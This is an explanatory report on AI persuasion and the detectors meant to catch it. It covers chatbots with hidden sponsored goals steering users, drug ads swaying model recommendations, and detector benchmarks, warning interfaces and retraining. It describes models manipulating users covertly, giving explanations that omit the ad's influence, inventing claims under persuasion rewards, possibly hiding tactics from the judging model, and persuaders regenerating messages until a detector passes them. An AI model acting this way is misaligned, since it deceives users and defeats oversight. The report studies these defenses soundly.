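Those who suspected the persuasive chatbot usually knew what it was promoting, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. But most people never became suspicious. Among the physicians, 49 of the 190 who made a harmful decision reported something unusual about the AI, but only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. The others may have thought a bad recommendation was an ordinary mistake.

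An assistant may be easier to catch when it uses recognisable tactics. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people were suspicious of the assistant with the list of tactics, compared with 13.2% for the one with only a hidden goal, but both led to about the same number of harmful choices. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company that wanted to steer customers without their noticing would have good reason to avoid the tactics that detectors look for.

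### When the model reads the advertisement

Showing a model an advertisement can also change the advice it gives. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 cases written by physicians. The researchers gave each model a case and a choice of treatments, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

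The advertisement described the drug but contained no instruction for the model to recommend it. It mostly changed the model's choice between treatments that were all reasonable, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A doctor checking one answer would therefore find nothing wrong with it. The influence can be seen only by comparing many answers with and without the advertisement.

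The effect also varied widely between companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a report on the French medical site iamedicale.org, it was more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. There was no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. These differences suggest that developers can reduce the problem, though the study does not show what caused them.

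When the models explained their choices in their own words, only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Some overlap is inevitable, because any argument for a drug will mention its benefits. A fairer comparison would use answers that chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement.

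A tactic detector would probably, and correctly, label such an explanation as evidence or a logical appeal. The label would not show that the model might have chosen another drug without the advertisement.

### Advertising in real chatbots

Companies have been adding ads to AI products for several years. Microsoft was already showing them in its Bing chatbot when Tang and colleagues ran their study, and Google added them to its AI search summaries in 2024. OpenAI, whose chief executive had once called advertising a "last resort", announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said the ads would be labelled and kept separate below the answers, and would not influence them. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of ads.

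OpenAI's announced design for advertisements in ChatGPT differs from most of these experiments. Tang and colleagues placed products within the answers, and the chatbots in the main book conditions had instructions to sell. The closest match is the chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and it had no reliable advantage over a search page. The 61.2% figure therefore measures what a chatbot could do with different instructions, not what advertisements in ChatGPT do now.

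The drug study is relevant if the model can read the advertisement. An advertisement added after the model has finished its answer can't change that answer. But if the advertisement stays in the conversation, or the user asks a question about it, the model's input for the next reply will include the advertiser's claims.

A shop that runs its own assistant, as Amazon does with Rufus and Walmart does with Sparky, controls both the catalogue and the assistant's instructions, and it may earn more from some products than from others. Customers see only the recommendations, so they can't tell whether a product gets a dull description because it is dull or because the shop earns less from it.

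## Can detectors protect people from persuasion by AI?

Researchers have built and tested detectors mostly on text written by people. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) examines whether persuasion by AI is harder to spot. It introduces a benchmark called Persuaficial, which contains about 65,000 persuasive texts that four language models wrote in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian.

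The English texts are based on human-written news paragraphs, posts by diplomats and officials on X, and Reddit's Change My View forum. Each model produced four versions of every persuasive passage: a paraphrase, a subtler version, a stronger version, and a new text based on a short summary. The same four models then acted as zero-shot detectors, deciding only whether a text was persuasive, without naming tactics.

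These are the F1 scores for English news:

| Detector | Human text | Paraphrase | Subtler | Stronger | Written from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all the English material, F1 was about 10% higher on text that models wrote from a summary than on human text, and 5% higher on passages that models strengthened. It was 20% lower on the subtler versions. The other five languages showed the same pattern. Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so AI authorship alone doesn't seem to help or hinder these detectors.

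Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that always answered "persuasive" would have an F1 of 0.67. Every detector scored lower than that on the subtler English versions, whatever the passages' source. Assuming the non-persuasive texts stayed the same, GPT-4.1 Mini's scores on news imply that it found roughly 60% to 70% of the human-written persuasive paragraphs but only a quarter to a third of their subtler versions.

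The subtler versions used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements. Caveats and flat descriptions were also the tactics most closely linked to people's choices in the experiment with book-selling chatbots. Annotators judged nearly all of a sample of the AI texts in Persuaficial to be persuasive writing, but nobody measured whether the subtler ones change readers' minds. If they have less effect on readers, some of the detectors' misses do little harm. Newer models, or models trained on examples, would probably miss fewer persuasive texts.

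### How many alerts would be right?

Suppose 8.8% of a model's responses contain a manipulative cue, the share Akbulut and colleagues reported for a model with a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Suppose a detector finds 90% of those responses and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 responses, 880 contain a cue, and the detector flags 792 of them. It also flags 912 of the 9,120 clean responses, so only about 46% of its 1,704 alerts are correct.

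In general, if *b* is the share of responses with a cue, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The next table keeps recall at 90% and uses three rates from the same study. The lowest rate comes from simulated conversations in which the model was told to help someone reach a decision.

| What the model was told to do | Responses with a cue | Alerts that are right, 10% false alarms | Alerts that are right, 1% false alarms |
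|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues | 30.3% | 80% | 98% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 46% | 90% |
| Help the user decide | 1.9% | 15% | 64% |

Reducing false alarms matters more here than catching the few cues a detector still misses. At the 8.8% rate, a detector that caught every cue but wrongly flagged 10% of clean responses would be right in only 49% of its alerts. A lower false-alarm rate looks achievable, at least on easy text. The study's LLM judge flagged only 1.9% of the helpful responses, so even if every flag was wrong, it can't have flagged much more than 2% of the clean ones.

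Alerts that are right 46% of the time are more useful to an investigator than to a chatbot user. An investigator can check the 1,704 flagged responses instead of all 10,000 and still see nine-tenths of the cues. A chatbot user who receives ten clean replies has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one false alert, if the errors are independent.

### Testing models before release

A developer testing a model usually wants to know how often it uses manipulative cues, and an imperfect detector can estimate this if its error rates are known:

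true rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

The hypothetical detector flags 17.04% of responses, so the estimate is (0.1704 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), which gives back the correct 8.8%.

The correction fails when a new model persuades more subtly than the texts used to measure the detector's errors. If recall fell to 45% and nothing else changed, the detector would flag 13.1% of responses and the formula would give 3.9%. The new model would seem to use manipulative cues half as often, when its cues were only harder to detect. Developers therefore need to check a sample of each new model's responses by hand, including responses the detector did not flag.

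Some developers already test for manipulation. Google published results on harmful manipulation in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. Akbulut and colleagues later described the methods in more detail and added the counts of manipulative cues. They note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related concepts in public documents about their models.

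The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, also covers harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it defines the term mainly by harmful outcomes, which a tactic detector doesn't measure. They suggest that counting cues could help predict a model's effect on people if the two were strongly linked, but their experiments found no consistent link. For now, a detector can show that a model uses more fear or guilt than its predecessor, but developers still need experiments with people to find out whether this changes the model's effect on them.

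### Auditing advertisements

Public advertising archives would be a good place to use detectors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to keep searchable archives of the advertisements they show, with the dates they ran and the main targeting criteria. A regulator could use a detector to find scarcity appeals, then use the dates to check whether the deadlines were real.

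No one appears to have published an audit that labels the advertisements in these archives by persuasion tactic. Such an audit would need a random sample of advertisements and a detector with known error rates for each tactic. Kumar and colleagues do not report these rates for their detector.

An advertising archive also leaves out most of what a chatbot says to its users. A recommendation written for one customer may never appear again, and only the company has a record of it. Outside researchers can audit a chatbot for persuasion by generating their own test conversations. Poungpeth and colleagues did this, but in April 2026 they described such audits as "practically non-existent".

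### Warning users during a conversation

Warnings can work very well when they are accurate. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For example, the chatbot might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat page, and the others used DISARM, an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics.

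After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It put a small tag under each reply that used a tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click to see the phrase that used the tactic, the tactic's name, how it might affect them and what hidden goal it might serve.

DISARM reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's goal by 78%, from 15.3 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased and were less inclined to act on it. DISARM had a far larger effect than "Sponsored" labels had on book choices, perhaps because people who saw its warnings were told that they were being manipulated and why, while a "Sponsored" label only shows that somebody paid.

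But the chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read that plan, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues had first tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. The model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The 78% is therefore closer to what warnings could achieve with a perfect detector than to what a browser extension could achieve today.

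The experiment also doesn't show that the tactic labels themselves protected people, because it tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together. A one-sentence warning that "this chatbot may be manipulating you" might have worked nearly as well. No one used DISARM with an honest chatbot. Warnings on good advice could make people reject it, and the researchers' early interviews suggested that repeated warnings would become a burden.

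Companies that run chatbots could come closer to DISARM's conditions than outsiders can. They know the instructions their models receive and may be able to read a model's reasoning before it replies. A company that has told its chatbot to favour certain products could disclose that without a detector, though it may not want to.

### Training models to use fewer tactics

A developer could also use a detector to change the model itself. Jose and colleagues did this with propaganda detectors. They trained one to classify whole articles and others to find individual techniques in sentences. The article detector had an F1 of 0.98 on its test set, and the technique detectors averaged 0.82.

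The researchers then gave three models the main claims of 1,000 news articles and asked them to write propaganda. The detector classed 99% of the articles from GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. The figure for GPT-4o was still 99% when the researchers added a standing instruction not to produce propaganda.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers made pairs of articles on the same claim, one propaganda and one not, and used them to train Llama in three ways:

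- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate the acceptable articles.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to prefer the acceptable article in each pair.
- **Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines imitation and preference in one step.

They tested each version by asking for propaganda on 250 new claims.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
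|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The detector had helped sort the training articles and then scored the model's output, so the model could have learned to write propaganda that this detector misses. But when two annotators read 50 articles from the ORPO version, one found a single piece of propaganda and the other found none, so this probably does not explain the overall result.

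The technique counts are less certain, because the detectors tend to react to wording regardless of context. One flagged "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, and another flagged a reporter's account of fans insulting a goalkeeper as name calling. Some of the drop from 24.1 to 1.8 may therefore have come from removing harmless emotional language. The study didn't test whether the retrained model could still write a good charity appeal, or whether its articles persuaded fewer people.

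*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* used a detector's labels as a training signal. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger model played a juror who gave a probability of convicting after each of three rounds. When rewarded for changing the juror's mind, the prosecutor learned to invent claims. With a sceptical juror, the smaller prosecutor's average gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

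The researchers then added a penalty for each unacceptable tactic that the detector found. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

reward = change in juror's belief − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics detected

The penalty cut unacceptable tactics by 55% to 57%, or by 60% to 72% when the models were first trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by much less than when only the juror's belief counted. The penalty reduced coercion, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, more than distortion, such as inventing evidence.

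After being taught to recognise invented claims, the prosecutors did so almost perfectly in tests but still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. A model that can detect a tactic may still use it if doing so earns a reward.

The same language model acted as the juror, the detector used to set the penalty, and the judge of the final results. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from prosecutors learning to hide tactics from that model. The Persuaficial results show that hiding them is possible. Checking the results with a second detector that was not used in training would help show whether it happened here.

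### The same labels can produce persuasion

Changing the minus sign in that reward to a plus would train a model to use the tactics. Even without training, a list of clearly defined tactics makes good instructions for a human or AI copywriter.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements that AI and people created based on authority, consensus (another name for social proof), scarcity and "cognition", which concerns how easily people can process a message. The 800 participants preferred the AI advertisements 59.1% of the time, and most often when they were based on authority (63.0%) or consensus (62.5%). In an earlier study with 400 people, AI advertisements tailored to personality traits were preferred 51.1% of the time, about as often as human ones.

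Participants were less likely to choose an AI advertisement when they correctly identified it as AI-made, but they still preferred the AI advertisements overall. The study measured preferences rather than purchases, so it doesn't show that the AI versions would sell more. But a few familiar labels were enough to direct AI to produce competitive advertisements at almost no cost each.

Detectors could also help persuaders avoid detection. Suppose a detector catches 90% of a company's manipulative messages. If the company can run the detector itself, it could generate 20 versions of each message and publish one that passes. If the detector's errors were independent across versions, at least one would pass 88% of the time. Real versions would share many features, so the chance would be lower, but the company could generate more versions.

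Researchers who train models to persuade mostly use a different signal, which is how far the listener moves:

- Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn it chose from 12 or 20 candidates.
- *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small model better at persuading another model, although it remained less persuasive than the leading models.
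- Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, read signals from a simulated listener after every turn, so that training could reward the particular moves that helped.

None of these methods requires a tactic detector. A persuader who can measure clicks, sales or changes of opinion already has a better guide to what works than a list of labels. Keeping detectors secret would therefore do little to prevent persuasive AI, though it might make the detectors harder to evade.

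### Who gains first?

Advertisers will probably benefit first, because they can use a detector that is often wrong. A mislabelled advertisement in a collection of examples does a marketing team almost no harm, but a false warning can lead a user to reject good advice. Several members of Kumar's team work at Adobe, which sells marketing software, and their paper lists recommending advertisements as one use of tactic detection, alongside understanding propaganda.

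Platforms are also well placed to run detectors, since they have the messages, the targeting rules and records of what people did next. They could use this information to remove manipulative advertisements or to sell more effective ones, and their income often depends on advertisers. The public has to rely on someone else to build and run a detector. People could benefit without doing anything if developers penalised manipulative tactics when training their models, but a company that sells through its own chatbot has less reason to do so.

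### Defenders or persuaders?

Detectors may help defenders more than persuaders, for several reasons. Persuaders can do without a detector because they have outcome data, while regulators and researchers often have only the messages. Models also tend to persuade overtly when they write freely, which makes their tactics easier to detect. Defenders can tolerate many mistakes when they are measuring how common tactics are or choosing which advertisements to investigate. Finally, the trial experiment suggests that a detector can reduce bad tactics without making a model useless at persuasion.

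A defender has to recognise every kind of manipulation, because a persuader needs only one version that gets past the detector. A persuader may also lose little effectiveness by avoiding the listed tactics. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, giving a list of tactics to an assistant that was steering people made no reliable difference to their choices. A detector could even do harm if a clean result led users to trust a chatbot that was steering them in ways the detector couldn't recognise.

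How well detectors protect people depends mainly on how much influence persuaders lose when they avoid detection. The book experiment offers a rough estimate, though the chatbot there was hiding its persuasion from people rather than from a detector. Having to hide it cut the chatbot's advantage over neutral descriptions by about 60%, from 34 percentage points to 14, which is still substantial.

This suggests that defenders have an advantage whenever they can force persuaders to hide what they are doing, but one experiment with cheap books is weak evidence. A better test would let some persuaders revise their messages until they passed a detector, while others wrote without one. People would then be randomly assigned to read one set of messages or the other and make choices with real consequences. If the revised messages were much less persuasive, publishing good detectors would favour defenders.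 If they were about as persuasive as the others, persuaders would mainly use detectors to learn what to avoid.

The same experiment could test warnings from a working detector, including its false alarms, with both manipulative and honest chatbots. The warnings would have to reduce the manipulative chatbots' influence without driving people away from honest advice. The experiment should also run for several rounds so that defenders can update their detector as persuaders adapt, because a single round would show only which side had adapted last.
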